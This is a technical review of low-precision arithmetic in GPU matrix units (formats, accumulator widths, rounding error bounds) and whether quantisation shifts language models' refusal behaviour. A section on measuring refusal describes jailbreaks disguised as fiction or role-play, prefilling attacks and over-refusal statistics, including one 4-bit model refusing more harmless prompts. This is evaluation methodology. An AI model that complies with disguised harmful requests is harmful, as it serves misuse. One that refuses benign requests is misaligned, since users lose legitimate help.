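# Low-precision multiply–accumulate and the safety behaviour of quantised language models

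## Quantised inference, dot products and refusal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication. For each token, the hardware multiplies large matrices of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the text so far. Each number in the result is a dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of two equally long lists and adding the products. In current models, the length of these lists, K, is in the thousands.

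Developers usually train models in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic, but serving them at that precision takes a lot of time and energy. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that the hardware has to read the entire weight matrix again for each new token, so time and energy grow with the number of bytes. Quantisation reduces the bytes by replacing each number with a nearby one from a small set that fits in 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, about a quarter the size of the original, and third parties often make them with a single command. People check that the copy is still capable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) points out that they mostly assume, without checking, that it still refuses the same harmful requests.

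### Number formats

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that places the point:

$$x = (-1)^s \cdot m \cdot 2^e$$

Here $s$ is 0 or 1, $m$ lies between 1 and 2 for ordinary ("normal") numbers, and $e$ is a whole number within some range. For example, 6.5 is $1.625 \cdot 2^2$. More exponent bits give a wider range and more significand bits give higher precision, so a format with few bits has to limit one or the other. The precisions and ranges below come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). Precision includes a leading 1 that the format does not need to store, and the gap is calculated from the precision.

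| Format | Significand precision (bits) | Gap between neighbours just above 1 | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | about 0.00000012 | $2^{-126}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP16 | 11 | about 0.001 | $2^{-14}$ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | about 0.008 | $2^{-126}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 0.125 | $2^{-6}$ | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

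FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits. BF16 covers almost the whole range of FP32 but has less precision than FP16. It cannot represent odd integers above 256, so the next value after 256 is 258. In names like E4M3, the numbers give the exponent bits and the stored significand bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2, which has a wider range but less precision, for gradients, which only training needs. FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a weight of 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6.

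Integer formats have no exponent. Instead, a block of numbers shares one scale factor, and each number is rounded to a whole multiple of it. *Optimize Llama.cpp with Arm I8MM instruction* (Cai, 2025) gives the steps for Q8_0, an 8-bit format in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary processors. The program divides the largest magnitude in a block of 32 numbers by 127 to get the scale, then divides each number by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. Multiplying that whole number by the scale recovers an approximation of the original.

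If the largest magnitude in a block is 2.54, the scale is 0.02. A value of 0.365 then becomes 18.25, rounds to 18 and is restored as 0.36. If the block also contains 25.4, the scale rises to 0.2 and 0.365 is restored as 0.4. A value of 0.08, which the finer scale represented exactly, is restored as 0. Jokar treats this as the main obstacle to going below 8 bits, because activations contain a few very large values and each one reduces the precision of every value that shares its scale.

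Four bits allow only sixteen levels, so quantisers divide values into small groups and store a scale for each. These scales also take up storage, so the default 4-bit format in Kaya's study, with groups of 64 weights, uses 4.5 bits per weight. Some integer formats also shift the grid by a zero-point $z$, so that $x_q = \mathrm{round}(x/s) + z$ for a scale $s$, which helps when the values in a group do not centre on zero. Low-bit floating-point formats often use shared scales as well. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (Cococcioni, Pagani and Rossi, 2025) applies formats of this kind to a small model, GPT-2, with each block of 8-bit floats sharing one power-of-two scale.

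### How a sum loses a term

Adding the products of stored numbers introduces an error separate from the error of storing them. Each multiply–accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which the hardware keeps in a register called the accumulator. The accumulator's fixed width limits how many digits of the sum it can keep after each step.

In this example, the four activations are 20, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the four weights are 6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The accumulator keeps three significant decimal digits and rounds to the nearest value.

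| Product | Exact running sum | Three-digit running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 6 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 120.30 | 120 |
| 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 120.70 | 120 |
| 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 121.06 | 120 |

Each of the last three products is lost when added to 120. The result is therefore 120, although the products are correct, every input is exact, and the best three-digit answer is 121. Adding the same products from smallest to largest gives 121, because the small ones first sum to 1.06, which is large enough to change the rounded total. The rounding rule matters as well as the order of addition. If the second product had been 0.70, rounding to nearest would have turned 120.70 into 121, while truncation, which drops the digits that do not fit, would have left 120.

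Binary accumulators behave the same way with longer registers. Once a BF16 running sum reaches 256, repeatedly adding 1 leaves it unchanged, because 257 is midway between the BF16 values 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. An FP32 running sum stops growing under the same additions at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million.

The table shows accumulation error with no storage error. Storage error with no accumulation error is just as easy to produce. Storing the four weights in FP4 rounds both 0.8 and 0.9 to 1, so adding the products exactly gives 121.20 instead of 121.06.

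This second case occurs on real hardware. Multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the products in a 32-bit integer register involves no rounding, as *EmuGEMM* (2026) notes, provided the sum does not overflow. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) gives the condition for an exact sum: the list length K, multiplied by the largest magnitude in each of the two lists, must not exceed the largest integer up to which the accumulator is exact. That limit is $2^{31}-1$ for a 32-bit integer register, which allows K up to 133,144 for entries of magnitude at most 127. A typical layer uses lists of only a few thousand entries.

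An FP32 accumulator does not guarantee exact sums of E4M3 products, because it can represent every integer exactly only up to $2^{24}$. E4M3's largest value is 229,376 times its smallest positive one, so a single product of two large values, counted in units of the smallest possible product, already exceeds that limit. Integer accumulation is exact only within a block that shares a scale. The block sums are then scaled and added together, usually in floating point, which introduces rounding.

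### Weights, activations and sums

The word "quantised" can refer to a model's stored weights, its activations, or both. Engineers specify these with a shorthand in which W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations; W8A8 and W4A4 follow the same pattern. Neither the word nor the shorthand specifies how the accumulator adds the products, although people often use "quantised" as if it did.

Even the activation format can easily go unrecorded. Han (2026), in *Beyond Bitwidth*, served Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia B200 chip with weights in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. One kernel (the small program that carries out the multiplication) combined those weights with FP4 activations, and another combined them with 16-bit activations. The scheme name did not distinguish the two, so Han's checker had to record the activation format separately. The activation format probably also affected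 the results. Han's final configuration was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the W4A4 version (4-bit weights and activations), but it had both 16-bit activations and extra protection for some weights, and Han could not isolate the effect of the weight protection.

A common kind of 4-bit build stores weights in 4 bits but multiplies them in 16-bit precision. *MARLIN* (Frantar, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used kernel that loads packed 4-bit weights from memory, expands each one to FP16, and multiplies it by FP16 activations. Expansion does not undo the rounding error, so a weight that quantisation moved from 0.365 to 0.4 is still 0.4 in FP16. But activations keep their 16 bits, and the sum can be computed as precisely as in an unquantised model. A sparse variant of the kernel, in code hosted by Hugging Face, uses an instruction with FP16 inputs and FP32 accumulation.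 A 2-bit kernel in *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), built on the same framework, also accumulates in FP32. However, when several of the chip's processors work on parts of one output, the original MARLIN adds their partial results in FP16.

In an FP8 build, weights and activations can both enter the multiplication as 8-bit numbers, so the hardware rounds the activations at every quantised layer and may also add the products less precisely. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix unit on Nvidia's H100 keeps 13 fractional bits when it aligns FP8 products for addition, compared with 25 for products of 16-bit inputs. The newer B200 keeps 25 for both. On an H100, an 8-bit build can therefore add less accurately than a 4-bit build that multiplies 16-bit inputs, even though the 8-bit build's weights are closer to the originals, so bits per weight is a poor guide to accumulation error.

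Not all 4-bit builds expand their weights to 16 bits. *LiquidGEMM* (2025) presents a kernel that expands 4-bit weights to 8-bit integers. The llama.cpp kernels that Cai optimised for Arm processors use an instruction that multiplies 8-bit integers into 32-bit sums. The choice can also differ between layers of one model. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes kernels for Apple's MLX software that use 8-bit activations for most of the large multiplications but leave one at W4A16. A study that reports only "4-bit" doesn't show which of these computations produced the model's replies.

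### Refusal and its measurement

A model trained only on raw text will continue almost any prompt. Safety tuning trains it further, on example conversations and ratings of its replies, to decline requests for help with serious harm while answering ordinary ones. This training adjusts the model's weights, so refusals are computed with the same dot products as everything else the model writes, and rounding affects them in the same way.

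The basic test measures the share of plainly harmful requests that the model fulfils, called the attack success rate. Kaya's study of three small chat models used 562 such requests. A harder test uses jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction or role-play. Kaya held back 400 of these from a public collection, WildJailbreak, for the final measurement.

A model that refused everything would pass both tests perfectly, so evaluators also send benign prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and count refusals of these as over-refusal. Kaya used 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. One 4-bit model that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled them, so its lower compliance cannot be explained by a better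 ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The tester then has to classify each reply as a refusal or not. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help", but this wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then supplies the material anyway. The method fails completely with prefilling, in which the tester writes the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there, because those words replace the opening where an apology would appear. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the request and reply against a set of criteria.

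Model judges also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. On replies that began with eight prefilled tokens, Kaya's judge agreed with human labels 78 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge classed 21.1 per cent of the replies as harmful, compared with 38.3 per cent under the human labels. Much of that gap came from a limit of 128 tokens per reply, which cut many answers off just as they began to comply. The judge counted a reply as harmful only if it contained harmful content, whereas the human labels also included replies that had clearly started to deliver it. The human labels all came from Kaya, so they are not an independent standard either. Changing the judge nearly doubled the measured rate, so a comparison between two builds is unreliable unless the same judge, criteria and length limit apply to both.

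A flip is a change in the judged label of the reply to one prompt, and a shift is the net change in the refusal rate over all prompts. Kaya's 8-bit builds flipped between 3 and 10 per cent of labels on the prefilled requests, but the refusal rate shifted by little more than one percentage point, and the shift was never statistically significant, because flips towards compliance and towards refusal roughly cancelled. Both measures are needed, since counting only flips would suggest that 8-bit storage damages refusal, while the rate alone doesn't show that individual users get different answers.

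### The question

A developer tunes and evaluates a model in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic. A service or a phone then runs it with fewer bits per number, and perhaps with an accumulator that is narrow or truncates. This could plausibly change which requests the model refuses. Lost terms change the output of a dot product, later layers work from the changed output, and the model picks its next token by comparing scores. If the scores for refusing and complying are close, a small error could decide how the reply begins.

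There is little direct evidence on how the accumulator affects refusal. Audits of quantised models compare builds that differ in their stored numbers and often in their kernels too, and Kaya notes that the audits disagree even about whether refusal goes up or down. Kaya's own experiments take more care over causes than most, altering the weights by amounts matched to the rounding error of 4-bit storage, but they do not vary how the computer adds. There seems to be no published experiment that keeps weights and activations fixed, changes only the width or rounding of the accumulator, and counts refusals.

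## How matrix hardware adds up products

Running that missing experiment would first require finding out what the accumulator does, and chip makers publish little about it. Most public knowledge comes from researchers who feed chosen numbers into a chip and infer its behaviour from the output. Khattak and Mikaitis did this for eleven Nvidia GPUs. They started with inputs that each expose one feature, such as the number of bits kept, and built a software model from the outputs. Then they compared the model with the chip on millions of random inputs and corrected the model until every bit matched. The random inputs were necessary because a model built from the targeted inputs alone failed to match the V100, Nvidia's first chip with matrix units, on 22.5 per cent of random FP16 cases. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) built bit-accurate models of ten Nvidia and AMD architectures.

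### One operation, step by step

A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core and AMD a matrix core, multiplies small tiles of two matrices and adds the result to a tile of running sums. For each entry of the output it computes

$$d = c + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_Nb_N$$

where $c$ is the running sum so far and $N$ is the number of products added in one go. This is a block fused multiply–add, or block FMA. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) defines its width as the minimum number of multiply–accumulate steps before the unit normalises and rounds. With K = 4,096 and $N$ = 32, a dot product takes 128 block FMAs, and each one takes the previous $d$ as its $c$.

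On Nvidia chips a block FMA usually goes like this:

1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs and keeps the product exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running sum.
3. It shifts every other significand to the right until all the exponents match.
4. It drops the bits that have moved past the last place it keeps.
5. It adds the aligned significands as if they were whole numbers, with spare bits for carries, so this step has no error.
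6. It normalises the total, shifting it until the leading digit is back in its standard position.
7. It converts the total to the output format, again dropping or rounding whatever does not fit.

All of the error comes from steps 4 and 7. For FP8 inputs on an H100, step 4 keeps 13 fractional bits. Suppose the running sum is 16 and the next 32 products are all 0.09375 × 0.03125 = 0.0029296875. The largest exponent is 4, because 16 is $1 \cdot 2^4$, so the last place kept is $2^{4-13} = 2^{-9}$, or about 0.00195. Each product is 1.5 times this value. The unit truncates each product to $2^{-9}$ and returns 16.0625 instead of 16.09375. This loses a third of the products' total, even though no single product is small enough to be truncated to zero. If each product were $2^{-10}$, all 32 would be truncated to zero. A B200 keeps 25 fractional bits and computes both sums exactly.

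More generally, if the largest exponent is $e$ and the unit keeps $f$ fractional bits, each smaller term loses less than $2^{e-f}$. One large product therefore makes the truncation coarser for all the others. A few very large activations already reduce precision in storage by stretching the scale that their neighbours share, and they can reduce it again during addition. Truncation also rounds every term toward zero, so the losses add up when most of the products have the same sign.

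Normalising only once, at the end, can make a sum depend on which inputs produced a product, even when the product's value is the same. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add 2.25 and two terms of $2^{-23}$. The small terms survived when 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but disappeared when it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit adds the exponents of the two inputs to get the product's exponent, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The higher exponent shifts the small terms past the last bit the unit keeps.

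*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* identifies another problem with adders of this kind. They are not monotonic, so raising an input can lower the output. For example, with the H100's 13 bits, adding 32 products of $2^{-10}$ to a running sum of 15.998046875 gives about 16.029, because the largest exponent is 3 and every product is kept. If the running sum is 16 instead, the largest exponent is 4, every product is lost, and the result is 16.

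### Compared with a chain of single additions

An ordinary processor core adds products one at a time. With fused multiply–add (FMA), each step computes one product exactly, adds it to the running sum, normalises the result, and rounds it to the nearest value under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. A dot product with K = 4,096 is therefore rounded 4,096 times. The H100's FP8 unit converts its total only 128 times, but it can truncate dozens of terms each time, so fewer conversions don't make it more accurate. Khattak and Mikaitis attribute this design to the relatively expensive logic needed to normalise and round after every FMA, which may not be worth it for AI workloads that tolerate rounding errors.

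Nvidia's matrix units behave like a chain of fused multiply–adds for 64-bit inputs. When Khattak and Mikaitis added 1 and two copies of $2^{-53}$ in different orders, the small numbers changed the total only if both came before the 1.

Within a single block, order makes no difference because the hardware aligns all the terms to the same exponent and then adds them exactly. The result does depend on which products share a block. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the grouping by inserting large numbers that cancel within a candidate group and checking whether the cancellation affected the rest of the sum. For a 16-product FP16 instruction, chips of the A100's generation add the running sum and the first eight products, then add the last eight to the result. The H100 adds all sixteen products and the running sum together.

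Badash and colleagues open with an example in which two chips add the same four products: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. An L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020. The matrix units alone seem unlikely to cause this difference. *Hawkeye* finds the same structure in both generations, and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two chips treat FP16 inputs identically. On either account, a block containing all four products returns 0, because 0.001 is smaller than the last place kept beside 65,504. The A100 would return 0.0020 if its software put the two large products in one block and the two small ones in another. In that case, the difference comes from the kernel, and predicting the sum requires knowing more than the chip.

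### When a single rounding matters

The word "fused" suggests that skipping the rounding of each product makes the result more accurate. For most of the formats in language models it makes no difference. An FP16 significand has 11 bits, so the product of two has at most 22, and FP32 can hold 24. A unit that rounded each product to FP32 before adding it would therefore lose nothing. BF16 products need at most 16 bits and E4M3 products at most 8. (BF16 products can fall outside FP32's range, but only for extreme inputs.)

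Fusing matters when the running sum is in FP16, because an unfused operation rounds the product from up to 22 significant bits to 11 before adding it. For example, if both inputs are $1 + 2^{-10}$, the exact product is $1 + 2^{-9} + 2^{-20}$. Rounding this to FP16 removes the last term, so adding it to a running sum of $-(1 + 2^{-9})$ gives 0. A fused operation adds the exact product and returns $2^{-20}$, which FP16 can represent.

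The product of two FP16 numbers can exceed FP16's range as well as its precision. Badash and colleagues had an A100 multiply 2,047 by itself. The result, 4,190,209, is a 22-bit number far above FP16's maximum of 65,504. With an FP32 output, the unit returned it exactly, which confirms that the unit doesn't convert the product to FP16 first.

### Accumulator widths by chip

This table gives Khattak and Mikaitis's results for FP32 output. The last column is calculated from the third and shows the value of the last place kept when the term with the largest exponent is 1.

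| Chips | Inputs | Fractional bits kept | Products per block | Last place kept beside 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 23 | 4 | 0.00000012 |
| A100, A30, A2 | FP16, BF16 | 24 | 8 | 0.00000006 |
| L40S, RTX 1000 Ada | FP16, BF16 | 24 | 8 | 0.00000006 |
| H100, H200, B200, RTX PRO 6000 | FP16, BF16 | 25 | 16 | 0.00000003 |
| L40S, RTX 1000 Ada | FP8 | 13 | 16 | 0.00012 |
| H100, H200 | FP8 | 13 | 32 | 0.00012 |
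| B200, RTX PRO 6000 | FP8 | 25 | 32 | 0.00000003 |

Every row truncates the total when it converts to FP32. If a kernel asks for FP16 output instead, the units round to nearest.

Because the output is always FP32, a kernel's documentation could describe any of these as "FP32 accumulation". *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) states as a general rule that tensor cores with an FP32 output type accumulate in at least single precision. FP8 accumulation on the H100 and L40S is well short of single precision, and the last place these chips keep is 4,096 times coarser than the B200's.

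The 13-bit figure has independent support from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which encountered the limit while training on the H800, a variant of the H100. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the precision at about 14 bits, presumably counting the digit before the point. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a 22-bit register that holds the running sum, with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 13 fraction bits. The running sum therefore has the same limited precision between blocks as within them. DeepSeek's kernels worked around this limit by promoting partial sums to FP32 every 128 products, but the technical report notes that a few FP8 frameworks still used the narrow sum by default.

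The differences between chips seem to matter much less for ordinary FP16 inference. Khattak and Mikaitis simulated matrix multiplication on several of the chips, and when each input was a single FP16 number, all the simulated chips were about equally accurate. With FP8 inputs, the H100 and L40S were the least accurate, as expected from their 13 bits. Changing the B200's final conversion from truncation to round to nearest, with the same number of bits, significantly reduced its error. These tests measured numerical error on random matrices and did not directly measure any effect on a model's replies.

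### Two routes for FP8 on the H100

The table's FP8 row for the H100 covers only one of the chip's two instructions that accept FP8 inputs. One is `wgmma`, which belongs to the H100's generation and runs on the native FP8 unit with its 13 fractional bits. The other is `mma.sync`, an older type of instruction. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.4* added FP8 support to it. Khattak and Mikaitis inspected the compiled code and found that on an H100 `mma.sync` first converts the FP8 inputs to FP16 and then uses the FP16 unit, which keeps 25 fractional bits.

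| Chip | Instruction | Unit that adds the FP8 products | Fractional bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | `mma.sync` | FP8 | 13 |
| H100 | `wgmma` | FP8 | 13 |
| H100 | `mma.sync` | FP16, after conversion | 25 |
| B200 | `mma.sync` | FP16, after conversion | 25 |
| B200 | `tcgen05.mma` | FP8 | 25 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | `mma.sync` | FP8 | 25 |

The conversion to FP16 is exact, so both routes on the H100 multiply the same numbers. In the earlier example, where 32 products of 0.0029296875 join a running sum of 16, `wgmma` returns 16.0625 and `mma.sync` returns the exact 16.09375. Unlike `wgmma`, `mma.sync` splits the 32 products between two passes by alternating pairs. It adds the running sum at the end of each pass and rounds to nearest, whereas `wgmma` aligns the running sum with the products and truncates. The same weights and activations can therefore go through two quite different accumulators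 on the same chip, depending on how the kernel is written.

On the H100, the faster instruction, `wgmma`, keeps the narrower sum. *BitDecoding* (2025), which presents a kernel for long-context inference, reports that relying solely on `mma` instructions on this generation of chips cuts peak throughput by 35 per cent. A kernel tuned for the H100 will therefore probably use `wgmma`, while one written to run on several generations may keep to `mma.sync` and get the wider sum, even if its author didn't choose it for that reason. The same `mma.sync` kernel would get 13 bits on an L40S. Reproducing an FP8 computation from an H100 therefore requires knowing the instruction as well as the GPU, contrary to Badash and colleagues, who write that they need to know only which GPU ran a computation.

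### AMD and Apple

In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) tested three generations of AMD data-centre chips and found three designs. For FP16 inputs, the MI100 adds four products and the running sum exactly, then rounds once to nearest. The MI210 and MI250 add products in pairs and round to nearest after every addition. These two chips also treat FP16 inputs below $2^{-14}$ as zero. The number is stored intact but becomes zero before the multiplication, so the loss comes from neither storage nor accumulation.

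The third design, CDNA 3, is in the MI300X. Its unit aligns eight FP16 products to the largest of them, truncates them at 24 fractional bits and adds them up before bringing in the running sum. If the running sum has the smaller exponent, the unit shifts it and rounds it down to 24 fractional bits. If the products' total has the smaller exponent, the unit rounds that total down to 32 fractional bits, adds the running sum, normalises the result and rounds it down again to 31. Finally, it rounds the result to the nearest FP32 value. Khattak and colleagues point out that the *MMA-Sim* paper gives 31 bits where the chip keeps 32, although the code published with it behaves correctly.

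Rounding down means rounding toward minus infinity, so it treats positive and negative numbers differently. When Khattak and colleagues added a product of 1 to a running sum of $2^{-24} + 2^{-25}$, the MI300X returned 1. With both signs reversed, it returned $-(1 + 2^{-23})$. Truncation on an Nvidia unit treats both signs the same way. The asymmetry seems to have little practical effect, because the running sum is often larger than the new products, and the unit then rounds down only far past the binary point. In the matrix tests, all three AMD designs had similar errors. The B200's error was larger and grew with the length of the sum, which Khattak and colleagues attribute to Nvidia's truncation of the final result.

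For FP8, the MI300X adds 16 products, with odd and even positions in separate groups, and keeps 24 fractional bits, far more than the H100's native FP8 unit. Its FP8 format also differs, with a largest E4M3 value of 240, compared with 448 in the format Nvidia uses. Moving an FP8 build from one chip to the other can change both the stored numbers and how they are added, so if refusal changed after the move, it would be unclear which was responsible.

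Apple does not document the accumulator in its GPUs. In *RIGEL*, Kumaresan (2026) tested the M4 Max's accumulator with a sum of 128 FP8 products, one equal to 448 and the other 127 equal to 0.0625. The exact total is 455.9375. Neighbouring FP16 values near 448 are 0.25 apart, so a kernel that added the terms one by one in FP16 would stay at 448. The M4 Max returned 455.9375, and Kumaresan concludes that it accumulates in at least FP32.

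The test rules out FP16 but doesn't quite establish FP32 accumulation, because 455.9375 needs only 12 fractional bits in binary and the H100's 13-bit unit would pass too. The better evidence for FP32 is Kumaresan's other finding, that the M4 Max has no dedicated matrix unit and does this work on its ordinary shader cores. FP8 multiplication there ran at 0.94 times the speed of FP16, even though it read half as many bytes, which suggests that the chip unpacks FP8 numbers and multiplies them in a wider format. All of this evidence comes from one machine. Apple's next generation, the M5, adds dedicated "Neural Accelerators" to the GPU, and their accumulators could be different.

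### FP16 running sums

Nvidia's matrix instructions also let a kernel keep the running sum in FP16, which lowers the guaranteed minimum precision to half. Modular's *mma_nvidia*, the documentation for a Mojo language module, lists FP16 accumulation as supported from the V100's generation onward. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the RTX 1000 Ada, which they class as consumer-grade, gave the same outputs as the L40S data-centre card on ten million random inputs, so a difference between a data centre and a home PC is more likely to come from the kernel. Two local inference programs could load the same 4-bit file and add its products in different formats.

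A block FMA reduces the error from keeping a running sum in FP16. If Kumaresan's 128 terms are supplied as FP16 inputs to an A100, it adds eight products before it rounds. The first block adds 448 and seven small terms to get 448.4375, which rounds to 448.5. Each of the 15 remaining blocks adds exactly 0.5, so the total is 456, the closest FP16 value to the right answer. Adding the same terms one at a time would have left the sum at 448. But if the small terms were 0.015, the sum would stay at 448 even with the block FMA, because eight of them come to 0.12, less than half the gap between neighbouring FP16 values.

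FP16's narrow range is harder to work around. Two products of 200 × 200 add up to 80,000, which exceeds the FP16 maximum, so the result is infinity even though the inputs are ordinary FP16 numbers.

### Integer accumulators and overflow

Integer units do not need to align anything, so only the size of the register limits how many products they can add exactly. The limit of 133,144 INT8 products for a 32-bit register applies if the quantiser leaves −128 unused. If it uses −128, the largest possible product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and the condition from Mazumder and colleagues guarantees an exact sum only up to 131,071 products. An exact sum is also the same whatever the order of addition or the block size. *EmuGEMM* uses an H100 instruction that takes 32 INT8 products at a time, and a chip that took 16 would produce the same 32-bit total.

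The same condition gives these limits for other combinations. INT4 values run from −8 to 7, and the FP32 column assumes a register that holds every whole number up to $2^{24}$.

| Inputs | 16-bit integer register | FP32 register | 32-bit integer register |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 × INT8 | 1 | 1,024 | 131,071 |
| INT4 × INT8 | 31 | 16,384 | 2,097,151 |
| INT4 × INT4 | 511 | 262,144 | 33,554,431 |

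A signed 16-bit register can overflow after adding just two INT8 products. If both are (−128) × (−128), their sum is 32,768, one more than the register's maximum of 32,767. A register that wraps around then holds −32,768, while one that saturates holds 32,767. If the quantiser avoids −128, overflow can't happen until the third product, when the sum can reach 3 × 127 × 127 = 48,387.

These are worst cases. Real products have mixed signs and partly cancel, so a typical sum would run longer before overflowing. If a wrapping accumulator overflows and the running total later comes back into range, the final answer is still correct, whereas a saturating accumulator permanently loses the excess. But if the final total doesn't fit, the wrapped result is off by 65,536 and can have the wrong sign, which is a much larger error than a floating-point accumulator makes by truncation. Designers who want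 16-bit accumulators therefore have to constrain the weights so that overflow can't happen.

Low-bit floating-point formats can also have exact sums, even FP4, which has the coarsest storage of any format discussed so far. Every FP4 value is a multiple of 0.5 with a magnitude of at most 6, so every product is a multiple of 0.25 with a magnitude of at most 36. By the same condition, an FP32 accumulator can add 116,508 of these products without error, provided they all share one scale, as they do within a scale block.

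Hardware seems to be moving toward floating-point formats with fewer than 8 bits. Mazumder and colleagues note that these are now the fastest formats on AI-focused GPUs, and that Nvidia's B300 runs INT8 at a reduced rate. They also found that 4-bit integers give no speedup over 8-bit integers on the Blackwell chips they examined, which carry out a 4-bit integer instruction as two 8-bit ones of half the depth.

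## How error grows along a long dot product

A sum of integers, or of FP4 products that share one scale, is exact until it no longer fits in the register. Most other accumulators introduce a small error at nearly every step, and a typical layer takes thousands of steps to compute each output. The total error depends on the size of these errors and, even more, on whether they have the same sign.

### The worst case

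The unit roundoff, $u$, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. With rounding to nearest, it is half the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, which gives $2^{-24}$ for FP32, $2^{-11}$ for FP16 and $2^{-8}$ for BF16.

In a chain of fused multiply–adds, step $k$ adds the product $p_k$ to the sum computed so far and rounds once:

$$\hat s_k = (\hat s_{k-1} + p_k)(1 + \delta_k), \qquad |\delta_k| \le u$$

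Substituting each step into the next gives

$$\hat s_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,(1+\delta_i)(1+\delta_{i+1})\cdots(1+\delta_K)$$

The first product goes through every rounding and the last goes through only one. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* quotes the standard lemma for such factors: if $Ku < 1$, multiplying up to K of them gives a number within $Ku/(1-Ku)$ of 1. The error in the sum $s$ is therefore at most

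$$|\hat s - s| \;\le\; \frac{Ku}{1-Ku}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i| \;\approx\; Ku\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i|$$

For K = 4,096 and an FP32 sum, $Ku$ is $2^{-12}$, so the error is at most about 0.024 per cent of the summed magnitudes. With an FP16 sum, $Ku$ is 2 and the lemma no longer applies. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), which presents a tool for checking GPU kernels, replaces the factor $1/(1-Ku)$ with $e^{Ku}$. The resulting bound is finite at any length, but for the FP16 sum it allows an error almost 15 times the summed magnitudes, which is too loose to be useful.

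The bound holds for any inputs that cause no overflow or underflow. An actual sum would come close to it only if nearly every rounding error were as large as possible and all of them pushed the sum in the same direction. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, use worst-case bounds to follow errors through a whole transformer because such bounds remain manageable when many different operations are chained together, though they accept that the results are conservative.

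### Errors that partly cancel

Rounding to nearest can go either up or down. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the typical total grows with the square root of K. Higham and Mary turned this into a bound in 2019. As Shi restates it, for any chosen $\lambda$,

$$|\hat s - s| \;\lesssim\; \lambda\sqrt{K}\,u\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i| \quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1 - 2K\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda^2(1-u)^2}{2}\right)$$

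With K = 4,096 and $\lambda = 6$, the error of an FP32 sum is at most about 0.0023 per cent of the summed magnitudes, with a probability of at least 99.98 per cent. This bound is roughly a tenth of the worst case. The matrix multiplication tests in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* show a similar gap on random data.

*Statistical Rounding Error Analysis for Random Matrix Computations* (2024) shows that the variance of the error grows as $K^3$ when the inputs have a non-zero mean, but only as $K^2$ when their mean is zero. This is because each rounding error is proportional to the running sum at that step. After $k$ steps, the sum is roughly proportional to $k$ if the mean is non-zero and to $\sqrt{k}$ if it is zero, so adding up the squared errors over all $K$ steps gives $K^3$ and $K^2$ respectively.

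Real rounding errors are not random, because a given kernel makes the same errors whenever it receives the same inputs. As Shi points out, the probability in the bound is therefore not a frequency over repeated runs. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges an older objection that roundoffs do not behave like random variables, and it derives one bound that does not assume independence. Later work assumes only that each error has mean zero given the errors before it.

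Even this weaker condition can fail. When a BF16 running sum is stuck at 256 and the kernel keeps adding 1, every step makes the same error of −1. Milder biases occur in ordinary use. In Shi's GPU tests, one correct kernel erred in the same direction in every run. Correct normalisation kernels erred in the same direction in 56 to 64 per cent of runs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from symmetric errors.

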